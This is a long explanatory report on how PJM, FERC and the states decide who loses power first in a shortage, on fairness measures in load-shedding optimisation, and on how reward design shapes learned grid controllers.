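PJM's grid serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants, well in advance, to be available when demand peaks. It also pays some customers to stand ready to cut their use. In the proposal it filed on 13 August, PJM (2026) reported that the auction for the year starting in June 2028 had fallen 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The auction for the year before had fallen 6,623 MW short. A gap of that size, a little under 5 per cent, leaves less spare capacity if plants fail on a very hot or cold day, though it doesn't make blackouts certain.

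PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030 and attributed 30,000 MW of that to data centres. PJM could not simply turn data centres away. Its independent market monitor had asked FERC to establish that PJM had the authority to do so, but RTO Insider reports that FERC dismissed the complaint in an order of 23 March because the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unlawful without that authority.

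PJM had proposed an earlier version in 2025. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Proposes Non-Capacity Backed Load Arrangements for New Large Loads* (2025), PJM would first have asked new large loads to volunteer for early cuts in exchange for not paying for capacity, and would have required some to accept them if too few volunteered. PJM's members later endorsed a voluntary registry to match large loads with new power plants. The board decided that the registry "would not provide sufficient assurance" of closing the gap, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

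### What PJM proposed

The plan covered any customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site that started taking power after 1 June 2027. At one kilowatt per home, 50 MW would supply 50,000 homes. A company could not avoid the plan by splitting a site into smaller buildings, because PJM would count affiliated buildings within a one-mile radius together. The plan applied to factories as well as data centres, though PJM expected most of the customers it covered to be data centres.

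A company could avoid early cuts by adding new generating capacity to the grid, either by building it or contracting for it. PJM would credit each plant with somewhat less than its full output, to allow for times when it is likely to be unavailable. If a 200 MW data centre added plants credited with 150 MW, the remaining 50 MW of its demand could still be cut early. PJM also planned a separate emergency auction for new power plants, and a share of that capacity could cover a large load instead.

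PJM's filing compares the present order of emergency steps with the one it wanted. In simplified form, the new order would have been:

| Step | Who gives up power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New large loads without new capacity | Added by the plan |
| 2 | Customers whom PJM pays to be ready, in two stages | Existing |
| 3 | Older large loads, by switching to back-up generators | Only under a federal emergency order |
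| 4 | Non-critical customers with back-up generation | Existing |
| 5 | Everyone else, by load shedding | Existing |

PJM's operators could change the order if events moved too fast. Normally, though, customers who had agreed to be cut and were being paid for it would have been cut after companies that had not volunteered. PJM reasoned that if the paid volunteers were cut first, they would shield the new data centres from most shortages, and the data centres would have less reason to bring new power plants.

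The plan would have applied only in years when PJM's auctions had left it short of capacity. Companies would have received compensation for each cut, unless they waived it, at up to half the penalty rate PJM charges suppliers who fail to deliver in an emergency. Households at step 5 would have received nothing. PJM also wanted to stop buying capacity for unsupported new large loads from 2029, so that their demand would not raise prices for everyone else.

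PJM would have given each local utility a number of megawatts to cut, in proportion to the new large load in its area that was not matched by new capacity. If one area had 600 MW of such load and another had 200 MW, an order to cut 400 MW would have been split into 300 MW and 100 MW. Each utility, rather than PJM, would then have worked out with its state which customers to cut.

### FERC's decision of 9 October

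FERC rejected the early cuts and the rules on bringing new capacity on the grounds that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC kept the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, which took effect on 12 October, according to Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*. PJM may file a new version.

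The first ground comes from the Federal Power Act, which gives FERC authority over wholesale power sales and interstate transmission but leaves retail sales to the states. A data centre that buys power from a local utility is a retail customer, like a household. Gayed quotes FERC's finding that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

PJM had tried to avoid this objection by sending orders only to utilities. To stay within federal authority, it had to leave open which customers would be cut, so in principle a state could have met PJM's order by cutting an old steelworks and sparing every new data centre. But PJM also had to reassure households. Its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a fact sheet for the public, promised that "certain new Large Loads would be curtailed before other customers". PJM could keep that promise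 only if the states went along with it.

The second ground concerns a rule that grid operators may not discriminate "unduly" between customers. PJM's filing cites earlier cases in which the test was whether the customers were similar in relevant ways. PJM argued that new large loads were different because of their size and how quickly they were arriving. It added that FERC had called large loads "a separate category of load" in June. It also noted that FERC had approved a service in the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool under which large loads accept interruptions until there is enough supply for them. FERC's October decision suggests that belonging to a separate category does not by itself justify being cut first.

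Consent may be part of the difference. In June, FERC commissioner Rosner (2026) supported interruptible service for data centres that are next to power plants and "willing and able" to limit what they take from the grid. PJM also described its plan as a bargain in which a company could connect years earlier if it accepted the risk of cuts. How voluntary this choice was depends on whether the company had a realistic alternative.

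FERC's decision left the existing order of cuts in place. Under it, a new data centre that has not volunteered for cuts has much the same claim to power as an older customer until late in an emergency. Anyone who thinks this order is unfair cannot treat it as neutral just because it was already in place.

### State rules and emergency orders

States can still set their own order of cuts. PJM's filing says that Virginia's utility regulator and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, are working together to draft model rules by 1 February 2027. The rules would let utilities cut power to designated large businesses or require them to use back-up generators. Utilities could do this after PJM had used up its other resources, including customers paid to reduce their use voluntarily, but before broad load shedding.

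The Texas legislature could settle the question itself because most of the state is on its own grid, where FERC does not regulate wholesale prices. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 75 MW for its large-load connection standards and lets the state's utility commission lower it. Large loads that connect after 31 December 2025 must have arrangements that let their utility cut them during load shedding, with exceptions for certain critical industrial and gas sites. Once ERCOT has deployed nearly all the reserves and paid demand cuts available in the market, it can also direct large loads with substantial back-up generation to run that generation or cut their demand.

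The law has a separate provision for new large loads that share a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT's September 2026 manual appears to implement it by adding a Level 2 step for users who have arrangements with a generator.

| Rule | Large loads covered | Their place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's rejected plan | New sites of 50 MW or more without new capacity | Before paid volunteers |
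| Virginia's draft | Large businesses that states designate | After paid volunteers, before broad load shedding |
| Texas law | Mainly new sites of 75 MW or more | After paid cuts, and during load shedding |

All three would protect households from some cuts, but they disagree about whether a new data centre should be cut before a factory that has agreed to be paid for accepting cuts. The data centre industry helped to write the Virginia draft, which puts data centres later in the order of cuts than PJM did. This is a reason to ask who else helped to write it, though it doesn't make the draft wrong.

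The federal government can also act in an emergency, as it did in October 2026 with the back-up power order that Combs reported. Step 3 in PJM's table depends on an order from the energy secretary that lets back-up generators run longer than their permits allow. Those permits exist largely to limit air pollution, so such an order shifts some of the burden of the shortage from people who would have lost power to people who live near the generators.

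### Should those who cause a shortage bear it?

PJM's main argument was that new large loads had caused the shortage and should therefore help to solve it. The first claim is well supported, since data centres account for nearly all the growth PJM expects. But the market monitor, whom PJM quotes, blamed the shortfalls in the auctions for 2026 and 2027 on existing data centres as well as new ones, and PJM's plan would have spared every data centre running before June 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that plants with roughly 15,000 MW of capacity have retired since 2022, more than twice the latest shortfall, so the companies that closed them contributed too.

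Even perfect data would not settle who should bear the shortage. Suppose a town has 100 MW of supply and 100 MW of demand, and a 50 MW data centre opens. The shortage would end if either the data centre or 50 MW of older customers left. Anyone who blames the data centre assumes that the older customers have a prior claim to the existing supply.

Putting existing customers ahead of new ones is a value judgment, and there are good reasons for it. Existing customers planned their lives around the supply they had, and a data centre company can often build somewhere else. But few people would apply the same principle to a family that moves into a new block of flats. PJM didn't apply it permanently. If its auctions secured enough capacity for three years in a row and a shortage then returned, only sites that opened after the new shortage began would count as new. A data centre that opened in 2028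 could therefore join the protected group even if its demand hadn't changed.

### Equal service and economic value

Opponents of a ranking can argue that customers who put the same demand on the grid should get the same service. Two identical 60 MW factories, one opening in May 2027 and the other in July, would have had different places in PJM's order. So would data centres of 49 MW and 51 MW. Ten unrelated 49 MW sites would have added 490 MW of demand, but none would have counted as a large load. PJM denied singling out customers "because they are new or large", but its definition covered customers based on those two facts.

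A threshold still has practical advantages. A utility can call one 200 MW customer much faster than 200,000 homes, and the registry would help operators find such customers. Engineers can measure how much control they gain with a threshold of 50 MW or 75 MW, but not how much unequal treatment that control justifies.

An economic argument could favour cutting either homes or data centres first. If a data centre would lose more money per megawatt-hour than nearby homes, a rule that minimises money lost would cut the homes first. But losses can vary greatly within one data centre. A company training an AI model may be able to save its progress and continue the next day, while a payment system may have to run without a break. Companies know their own losses better than the grid operator does, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them.

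PJM's exemption would have revealed something about these costs, much as priority service does, because a company that badly needed uninterrupted power could pay for a new plant, while one with flexible work could accept the cuts. But the choice is only informative if companies can get new capacity in time. Gayed describes an agreement in which Google will buy 890 MW of new output from upgrades to existing nuclear plants. The first upgrade should be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. A company that opens a data centre in 2027 without such a deal might have no practical way to avoid the early cuts.

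### Hospitals that depend on data centres

A data centre may hold a hospital's patient records or run the software that sends out ambulances. Cutting its power to protect households could then harm those same households. The Texas lists of protected circuits failed in a similar way when they left out gas sites that power plants depended on.

The severity of the danger depends on facts a regulator could check, such as whether the hospital's software can run somewhere else and how long the building's back-up generators last. Under PJM's plan a site could switch to back-up power instead of shutting down, so an early cut might not interrupt its services. Exempting every data centre because some serve hospitals would protect far more computing than necessary. Exempting only particular services would be more precise, but somebody would have to decide which were essential and check that companies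 had described them honestly.

### Cutting demand does not build power plants

Critics also argued that PJM was using cuts as a substitute for supply. The energy company Exelon objected to the 2025 version, saying that reliability rules do not let a grid operator "pre-arrange routine load shedding of a designated customer class" instead of securing enough supply, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, said the 2026 plan would cut power only when conditions on the day required it, according to Power Magazine.

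The physical point is correct. A cut can get the grid through a bad evening, but the shortage remains until someone adds supply or demand falls. Gayed reports that only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades won contracts in the latest auction, compared with a shortfall of 6,831 MW. But PJM described the cuts as interim, and its exemption was meant to encourage new plants. Whether it would have done so is a factual question that nobody can now answer, because the plan never took effect. The proposal to stop buying capacity for unsupported large loads could also have made cuts more likely, because nobody would have bought capacity for companies that didn't bring their own plants.

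Gayed thinks FERC's decision was right on the economics as well as the law, but he describes its reasoning as narrow and legal. In a separate case about supply, FERC accepted PJM's emergency auction for new plants on 29 September but suspended it until 28 February 2027 while it considers who should pay. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the Energy Department wants PJM to track each project, partly so that the customers who make new plants necessary can be charged for them. This raises the argument about causation again, now over bills.

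On 16 November the major grid operators filed proposals with FERC for connecting large loads. PJM proposed to study requests from new power plants and new large loads together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity, and clearer costs. A faster review could help supply catch up with demand, but it will not lead to a new plant before 1 June 2027, when the first of PJM's two short years begins. If the Virginia draft is finished on time, the states will have had it for four months by then. In a state that adopts no ranking, utilities will have to meet a severe shortage with the plans they already have.

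## Writing fairness into the optimisation

A ranking such as PJM's determines which class of customer loses power first, but not how to divide a cut within a class, and most homes are in the same class. Engineers can make that division explicit by adding a rule for sharing cuts to the load-shedding problem, alongside the power balance and the line limits. The rule can be a new objective, a constraint, or a set of weights that changes after each outage.

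Spreading a cut more evenly can mean cutting more power in total. Researchers call the extra amount the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (total cut under the fair plan − smallest possible cut) ÷ smallest possible cut

If 100 MW is the least an operator could cut and the fair plan cuts 129 MW, the price of fairness is 29 per cent. Some studies calculate it from money instead of megawatts.

### Equal percentages, and equal what?

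The simplest rule cuts the same percentage everywhere. If *s* is the power cut at a place and *D* is its demand, then

*s*₁ ÷ *D*₁ = *s*₂ ÷ *D*₂ = … = *sₙ* ÷ *Dₙ*

A utility can approximate a 23 per cent cut to every house by keeping each circuit off for 23 per cent of the time, since it can't switch off part of a house. The rule is quick to apply and singles nobody out. Its drawback, according to *Fair Division Algorithms for Electricity Distribution* (2022), is that places unharmed by the original fault also lose power.

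Percentages are also only one of the things a utility could equalise. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for full equality to 1, shows how much this matters. If *x* is what each of *n* places loses, then

*G* = sum of the differences between every pair of *x* values ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1) × average *x*)

The table applies it to the 30 MW shortage in the three invented districts, where A has 100 meters, B has 20,000 and C has 30,000.

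| Cut from A, B and C | Gini, percentage of demand lost | Gini, megawatts lost | Gini, kilowatts lost per meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8, 9.2 and 6.9 MW | 0 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 10, 10 and 10 MW | 0.22 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.06, 12 and 18 MW | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0 |

Each plan is perfectly equal by one measure but clearly unequal by another, in some cases nearly as unequal as possible. All three cut exactly 30 MW, so fairness requires no extra cuts and efficiency gives no reason to prefer any of them. The last plan leaves A's factories almost untouched while C loses 60 per cent of its power. Whether that is fair depends on whether a factory's meter should count the same as a flat's.

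### Protecting the worst-off

A second approach limits the largest loss and pays no attention to the average. The min-max rule adds one variable, *t*, and asks the solver to

minimise *t*, with *sᵢ* ÷ *Dᵢ* ≤ *t* for every place *i*

The problem stays linear, so ordinary software can solve it. Sundar and colleagues link the rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequalities only if they left the worst-off people better off than equality would.

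Min-max has a serious flaw when the operator cannot help the worst-off. If the only line into district C fails, C loses all its power and *t* is 100 per cent whatever the operator does. A plan that keeps A and B fully supplied then gets the same score as one that blacks them out. The leximin rule fixes this by first making the largest loss as small as possible, then the second-largest without worsening the first, and so on.

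*Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a small example. Three households each need 2 kW, and the power station can supply 4 kW. Household 3 has its own line, but the line to household 2 runs through household 1, so household 2 can have power only when household 1 does. Households 2 and 3 can never be on together, because all three would then be on and would need 6 kW. So the most that every household can be guaranteed is power for half the time.

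One schedule supplies households 1 and 2 for the first half of the day and household 3 alone for the second half. Each household gets power for half the day, but 2 kW goes unused while household 3 is supplied alone. An alternative schedule uses that power by keeping household 1 on all day, without reducing supply to the others. The two schedules are equally good under a rule based only on the worst-off household, but leximin selects the alternative.

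Hartman and colleagues prove that even the first step in finding such a schedule, finding the best guarantee, is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. If supply is exactly half of demand, giving everyone power for half the time requires splitting the households into two groups with identical total demand, and the number of possible splits doubles with each household added. For tree-shaped networks, where a single path runs from the station to each home, they provide a method that comes as close to leximin as the user likes in a reasonable time. Their work is theoretical and doesn't include a test network, so they report no price of fairness.

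### Capping inequality

An engineer can also keep the usual objective and rule out plans that are too unequal. Fang and colleagues did this by limiting the Gini coefficient of the percentage of load cut at each bus. On their 14-bus network, a limit above about 0.8 changed nothing, because the cheapest plan already met it. Below about 0.3, the cuts reached most of the buses. A limit of 0.05 produced the almost even spread described earlier, which cost about 1.3 per cent more.

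The formula weights every bus equally, although one draws 188 MW and another 7 MW. Cutting one megawatt changes the small bus's percentage about 27 times as much as the large one's. If the large bus serves more people, each of them has less influence on the score.

The fairness scale that Sundar and colleagues used in their damage tests comes from a different constraint, ε-fairness (epsilon-fairness):

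(1 − *ε* + *ε*√*n*) × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²) ≤ *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ*

Squaring gives large cuts more weight, so the left side grows when a few places take most of the burden. Here *ε* is the lowest score a plan may have. A score of 1 means equal cuts in megawatts, so the equal-percentage plan for the three districts scores only 0.91. Raising *ε* makes the fairness requirement stricter and can only rule plans out, so a regulator who raises it knows in advance that the smallest possible total cut will stay the same or rise.

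That isn't true of another method they tested, which raises each cut to a power *p* and minimises the sum. With *p* at 1 this is ordinary load shedding, and as *p* increases it approaches min-max. In 5,166 of the 9,765 damage cases, the price of fairness did not rise steadily with *p*. At *p* = 10, the method cut more than 7,000 times the minimum in the worst case. A small cut raised to the tenth power adds almost nothing to the sum, so the solver may make many small cuts to reduce the largest one slightly. Ratios that extreme presumably arise when the minimum cut is tiny.

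The worst cases for ε-fairness were much milder but still substantial. They required cutting 24% more power than necessary at *ε* = 0.1, 74% more at 0.3, 234% more at 0.7 and 402% more, or about five times the necessary amount, at 0.9.

These experiments also show that giving some loads priority does little to make the cuts more equal overall. Doubling the weight on two loads protected them but only lowered the average Gini coefficient from 0.86 to 0.85. Priority weights can, however, be combined with the fairness constraint. With *ε* at 0.4, the extra weight reduced the two loads' share of the total cut from 21 per cent to 6 per cent, while the constraint spread the rest among the other loads. A utility could use this combination to protect a hospital without concentrating the cuts in one neighbourhood.

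### When equality makes everyone worse off

Equal sharing increased the total load shed by about 1 per cent in Fang and colleagues' study and by up to 400 per cent in Sundar and colleagues' study. The kind of damage probably explains much of the difference. Fang and colleagues removed a generator and left the lines intact, so power saved in one place could supply another. Sundar and colleagues damaged five lines at a time, which often left no route for power to reach the people who lacked it.

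Suppose again that the line into district C has failed, and that a regulator has capped the Gini coefficient of the three districts' percentage cuts at 0.5. To comply with the smallest possible total cut, the operator must also cut A and B by 25 per cent each. This raises the total cut from 30 to 55 MW, an increase of 83 per cent, and nobody in C is better off.

Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a decisive objection to using an equality constraint alone on a damaged network. Some fairness rules avoid this problem. Leximin, for example, would leave A and B as they are. An engineer who prefers a cap can add a final step that overrides it to restore any power the network can deliver without cutting anyone else further.

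### Remembering past outages

A plan that looks unfair on one evening may be fair over a whole season, and a series of plans that are each defensible can still black out the same town every time. California's wildfire shut-offs raise this problem because switching off different combinations of lines may reduce the fire risk by about the same amount but black out different communities.

Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, gave the software a memory. Each place has a tally of the power it has lost, which the software updates daily:

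today's tally = 0.9 × yesterday's tally + yesterday's cut

An outage therefore loses half its influence in about a week. The next day's objective combines two parts:

*β* × (total cut ÷ total demand) + (1 − *β*) × (sum of tally × cut ÷ sum of tally × demand)

The tally acts as a weight, so the optimisation is less likely to cut a place today if it lost power yesterday. *β* sets how much the total matters compared with past outages.

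They tested the method on a simulated network of 73 buses and 120 lines, mapped onto the south-western United States. The simulation covered ten days of high fire danger in June 2021 and used real demand patterns from California and official fire forecasts. Each day the software first chose lines without regard to fairness, then chose again using the tally, and could accept up to 5 per cent more fire risk. With *β* at 0.75, the software spread the outages much more evenly, while the total cut rose by 1 per cent and the fire risk by 0.3 per cent. The added fire risk is small, but it shifts part of the burden from people without power to people who live near the lines.

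Kody and colleagues also tried minimising the gap between the places that lost the most power and those that lost the least. With *β* at 0.25, this made the outages almost uniform, but the total cut rose by 30 per cent. They suspect that the solver cut power unnecessarily in well-supplied places because that narrowed the gap. At some settings, this method cut more than 40 per cent of all demand.

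The tally avoids this because cutting more power can never improve its score. Engineers can usefully test any proposed fairness rule for that property before running a simulation. It is less certain that the trade-off would be as small on real grids, since the test network had many generators and plenty of alternative routes. Some results also became erratic when fairness was weighted heavily in the objective.

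### Equal turns and unequal harm

Rotation is the most familiar fairness rule, and it has a price as well. Maqsood, Zhang and Corzine (2018), in *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming*, simulated a 30-day shortage of 500,000 MWh across 30 zones, of which 21 were residential, six industrial and three commercial. They gave each zone a damage formula based on the number of outages, *k*, and the length of each, *d*:

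damage = *a*₁*dk* + *a*₂*d* + *a*₃*k*

Factories got a higher *a*₃, because restarting machinery is expensive and a few long outages suit them better. Homes got a higher *a*₂, because their back-up batteries last only a few hours. Giving every zone one-hour turns in order caused 465,640 units of damage, 29 per cent more than the 360,210 from the least damaging schedule the researchers found.

That figure depends heavily on coefficients that Maqsood and colleagues assumed rather than measured. An hour without power counted for 500 to 600 units in a commercial zone and 50 to 150 anywhere else. They also limited commercial zones to 20 outages a month, each lasting at most half an hour, while homes could have up to 200, each lasting up to two hours. Someone who placed a higher value on having power at home in the evening would calculate a smaller loss from equal turns.

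The cheaper schedule had its own fairness rule, which limited the difference in damage between zones with consecutive numbers. As a result, residential zones numbered close to the commercial zones had far fewer outages than those numbered close to the industrial ones. The rule treats neighbours alike if zones are numbered by location, but otherwise a family's outages depend on where its zone appears in a list.

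Homes that take equal turns without power can also suffer unequal harm. In *Algorithms for Fair Load Shedding in Developing Countries*, Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2018) simulated shortages for 372 homes, using summer data from Austin and only appliances that are also common in Nigeria. They measured the discomfort of an outage by comparing a home's normal electricity use at that hour with its use at other times. Under three of their rules, no home was disconnected again until every other home had been.

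| Which home goes next | Total disconnections | Total discomfort | Discomfort of worst-off home | Gap between worst-off and best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest current user | 74,857 | 48,830 | 174 | 126 |
| Random choice | 86,307 | 53,073 | 192 | 138 |
| Least discomfort | 95,538 | 52,803 | 209 | 149 |

Under all three rules, the number of disconnections differed by at most one between any two homes. Yet the worst-off home suffered more than three times as much discomfort as the best-off, because some people lost power while they were cooking and others while they were out.

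The rule that selected homes by least discomfort did worse than cutting the heaviest users first, even in total discomfort. Homes that would hardly notice an outage are using little power, so the utility has to disconnect more of them to cover the same shortage. The rule did cause the least discomfort per disconnection, so a utility could call it the kindest by choosing that statistic. None of these figures measures medical need.

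### Which groups to compare

The rules so far compare places or homes, but policymakers often care about groups of people, such as poor households or racial minorities, who are scattered across many places. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when planners try to reach these groups using a vulnerability index.

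Their model selects which power lines to bury in a synthetic version of the Texas grid. Buried lines don't start wildfires, so they can stay on in dangerous weather. The test covered five days in June 2021 with a budget of $1 billion. Some versions imitated Justice40, a Biden administration initiative that aimed to send 40 per cent of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. A federal index, the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, identified the census tracts that qualified. Other versions applied min-max to five racial and ethnic groups, minimising the largest percentage of demand that any group lost.

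| Planning rule | Demand cut, all Texans | Demand cut, Indigenous Texans |
|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| Smallest total cut | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40% of the budget to disadvantaged tracts | 0.35% | 1.07% |
| 40% of the reduction in cuts to disadvantaged tracts | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| Min-max across groups | 0.49% | 0.75% |

The two rules meant to help disadvantaged communities left Indigenous Texans with more outages than a plan that ignored disadvantage. Pollack and colleagues tried a second index, which made things worse for Indigenous Texans in one version and slightly better (0.88 per cent) in the other.

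They attribute this partly to averaging, because an index gives a whole census tract one label. Indigenous people make up less than 5 per cent of residents even in the tracts where they are most numerous, so their neighbours' incomes and housing determine the label. The rules also seem to have directed money to places where burying a line is expensive or few people live, so the same budget protected fewer people.

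Min-max helped Indigenous Texans, whom the indices had missed, but it increased total load shedding by 48 per cent. Indigenous people make up less than 1 per cent of Texans. If they account for about 1 per cent of demand, everyone else lost more than 70 additional megawatt-hours for each one Indigenous Texans were spared. Adding one of the index rules to min-max reduced the increase in load shedding to 24 per cent, with Indigenous Texans losing 0.79 per cent of their demand. Someone can reasonably accept this trade, since other groups still lost less than 0.7 per cent of their demand, but min-max would have made it at almost any ratio of others' losses to the worst-off group's gain. Min-max also needed the kind of final step described earlier, because cuts in places with no members of the worst-off group did not affect its score.

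Objectives that name racial groups are controversial for other reasons. A utility can't bury a line for some residents of a street and not others, so people would get better or worse equipment depending on who lives near them. Supporters can answer that this already happens when planners ignore race, as the Texas blackouts suggest. Whether such an objective is lawful depends on local discrimination law. Kody and colleagues' tally is less contentious because it names no group and helps any community that has repeatedly lost power. But it doesn't account for one community suffering more than another from the same outage. Income-based equity weights, like those economists apply to VOLL, could partly account for this, though they are also disputed.

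### Six definitions of a fair grid

Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024) measured how much the choice of principle can change a verdict. Their subject was where Europe should build power plants rather than who should lose power, but the problem has the same form. They modelled a net-zero electricity system for 28 countries in 2050 and generated 696 versions that cost up to 15 per cent more than the cheapest. They then calculated a Gini coefficient for each version under six principles:

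- Equality: the same generating capacity per person.
- Capability: capacity in proportion to economic output.
- Historic responsibility: capacity in proportion to past carbon emissions.
- Self-sufficiency: production in proportion to each country's demand.
- Land burden: the same share of available land in use.
- Grandfathering: each country keeps its present share of capacity.

The best Gini coefficient among the 696 versions ranged from 0.064 under one principle to 0.386 under another. A government could therefore accurately describe Europe's fairest grid as either almost equal or clearly unequal. Countries' rankings also change with the measure. Luxembourg, which imports about 80 per cent of its electricity, comes last or second to last on four of the measures for 2022, but it already uses a large share of its available land. Norway does well on those four measures but uses a small share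 of its available land.

The researchers sampled extreme designs, such as the one with the most solar power Germany could have within the budget, and did not search directly for the lowest Gini coefficient. A targeted search might find fairer grids under every principle, but it would not show which principle to use. Two of the six principles, grandfathering and historic responsibility, resemble positions in the dispute over data centres. Grandfathering would favour existing customers, while historic responsibility would put the burden on whoever caused the shortage. Vågerö and colleagues call the usual approach of minimising cost "far from value-neutral", because it assumes that inequality doesn't matter or that someone will correct it later.

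### The field in 2026

Researchers have many formulas for fairness but don't agree much on when to use them. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on local grids, most of it about rooftop solar power and access to the network rather than load shedding. They found no common definitions, no systematic reasons for choosing one measure over another, and few studies that clearly report the price of fairness. They also warn that it is unclear what value to choose for adjustable measures such as ε-fairness, or how much changing that value alters the outcome.

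Some of these approaches could suit load shedding. A threshold rule, for example, minimises the total cut until inequality passes a set level, then gives priority to fairness. It would accept a larger total cut only to reduce large inequalities, although somebody would still have to set the level.

Existing estimates of what is lost by adding fairness are hard to compare. Sundar and colleagues report worst cases in megawatts, Fang and colleagues report results for a single generator failure, and Maqsood and colleagues report a cost in units they assumed. All of these estimates come from simulations. A utility that wants to know what its own customers would lose will have to run the calculation on its own network, for the kinds of failure it expects.

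Newer work considers fairness beyond the power cut itself. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) applies fairness to repairs by dividing a utility's territory among its repair centres. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) studies virtual power plants, in which a company pools many customers' batteries and flexible appliances. It finds that a fairness rule can reduce the energy the company collects at a given moment, but that spreading the burden raises the amount customers make available. In that setting, measuring over one evening would overstate how much energy the rule loses in the long term. The result may not extend to households on a load-shedding list, because they never volunteered and can't withdraw.

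## How learned controllers take on values

An engineer who adds a fairness rule to an optimisation problem can point to the line that contains it. Such a rule is harder to locate in a learned controller, because an algorithm sets the controller's decision rule during training. The people who build the controller still influence who loses power, through what they reward, which emergencies they simulate and when they stop training.

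### What AI does on the grid in late 2026

Power companies already use AI for forecasting and for planning how to run their plants. Larson (2026) reports in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* savings at two American companies of $20 million from dispatch optimisation and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Wilden (2026) writes in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities also use AI to rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven results and the difficulty of auditing AI hold back wider use. One expert said most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit that warned of utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

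In control rooms, AI mainly gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that could give operators real-time recommendations. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an AI tool from an American national laboratory that helps operators interpret alarms. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the federal Genesis Mission is funding more tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Khan's *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) describes PJM's first summit on applying AI to its own work, held on 15 October, as a chance to exchange ideas.

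| Use of AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | In use |
| Planning how to run power plants | In use |
| Alarms and advice for operators | Partly in use, partly in development |
| Fast approximations of a load-shedding optimiser | Tested in simulation |
| Learned control of lines, generators and customers' demand | Tested in simulation |

Relays on a grid already act without waiting for an operator, but they follow rules that people wrote. It is unclear whether any utility lets a learned controller disconnect customers without an operator's approval. The experiments that show how such controllers behave took place in simulation.

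Forecasts and advice can carry values even when a person makes the final decision. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the grid-software vendor OATI, warns that a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. How engineers train a forecast also matters. In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning*, Pashaki, Maleki and Badiee (2026) trained their forecasts to minimise squared error, a standard measure that penalises a forecast equally for being 10 MW too high or 10 MW too low. On a real grid, forecasting too little demand can lead to an emergency, while forecasting too much usually just costs money.

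### How a controller learns

Most learned grid controllers come from reinforcement learning. At each step, the controller receives a list of observations, such as the load on each line, and chooses an action. A simulator calculates what happens next and returns a reward, which is a single number. Over many thousands of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the controller's decision rule, called its policy, to increase this total:

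*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Each *r* is the reward at one step, and *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. Pashaki and colleagues set it to 0.99 and used steps of one hour, so a loss 24 hours ahead counts for 79 per cent of the same loss now. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, kept most of the default settings of a software package that also sets *γ* to 0.99. But their steps last five minutes, so a loss 24 hours ahead counts for only about 6 per cent. The choice of *γ* affects how readily the controller will risk an outage tomorrow to avoid one today, though an engineer may regard it as a technical setting.

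### What the reward counts

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, provide nine simulated planning problems for testing learned controllers. In one, the controller turns power plants on and off, and its reward is the negative of this total:

fuel cost + cost of starting and stopping plants + penalty for unmet demand + penalty for too little reserve

If every unserved megawatt-hour carries the same penalty wherever it occurs, the controller is trained on the equal-weights rule. The total penalty is the same whether one district loses power for ten hours or ten equal districts lose it for an hour each, so the penalty doesn't train the controller to rotate outages.

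The size of the penalty determines when the controller sheds load. Suppose starting an extra plant would cost $20,000 and supply 10 MWh that customers would otherwise lose. If the penalty is $1,000 per MWh, the controller gets a higher reward by leaving them without power, but at $3,000 per MWh it gets a higher reward by starting the plant.

Ramanujam and colleagues keep a separate score for breaking safety limits, which some training methods hold below a ceiling instead of trading it against money. In the problem about running plants, overloading a line counts towards the safety score, while unmet demand is part of the economic reward. In the problem about where to build plants, a region's unmet demand counts towards the safety score. The designers thus classified the same loss to customers as an expense in one problem and a safety violation in the other.

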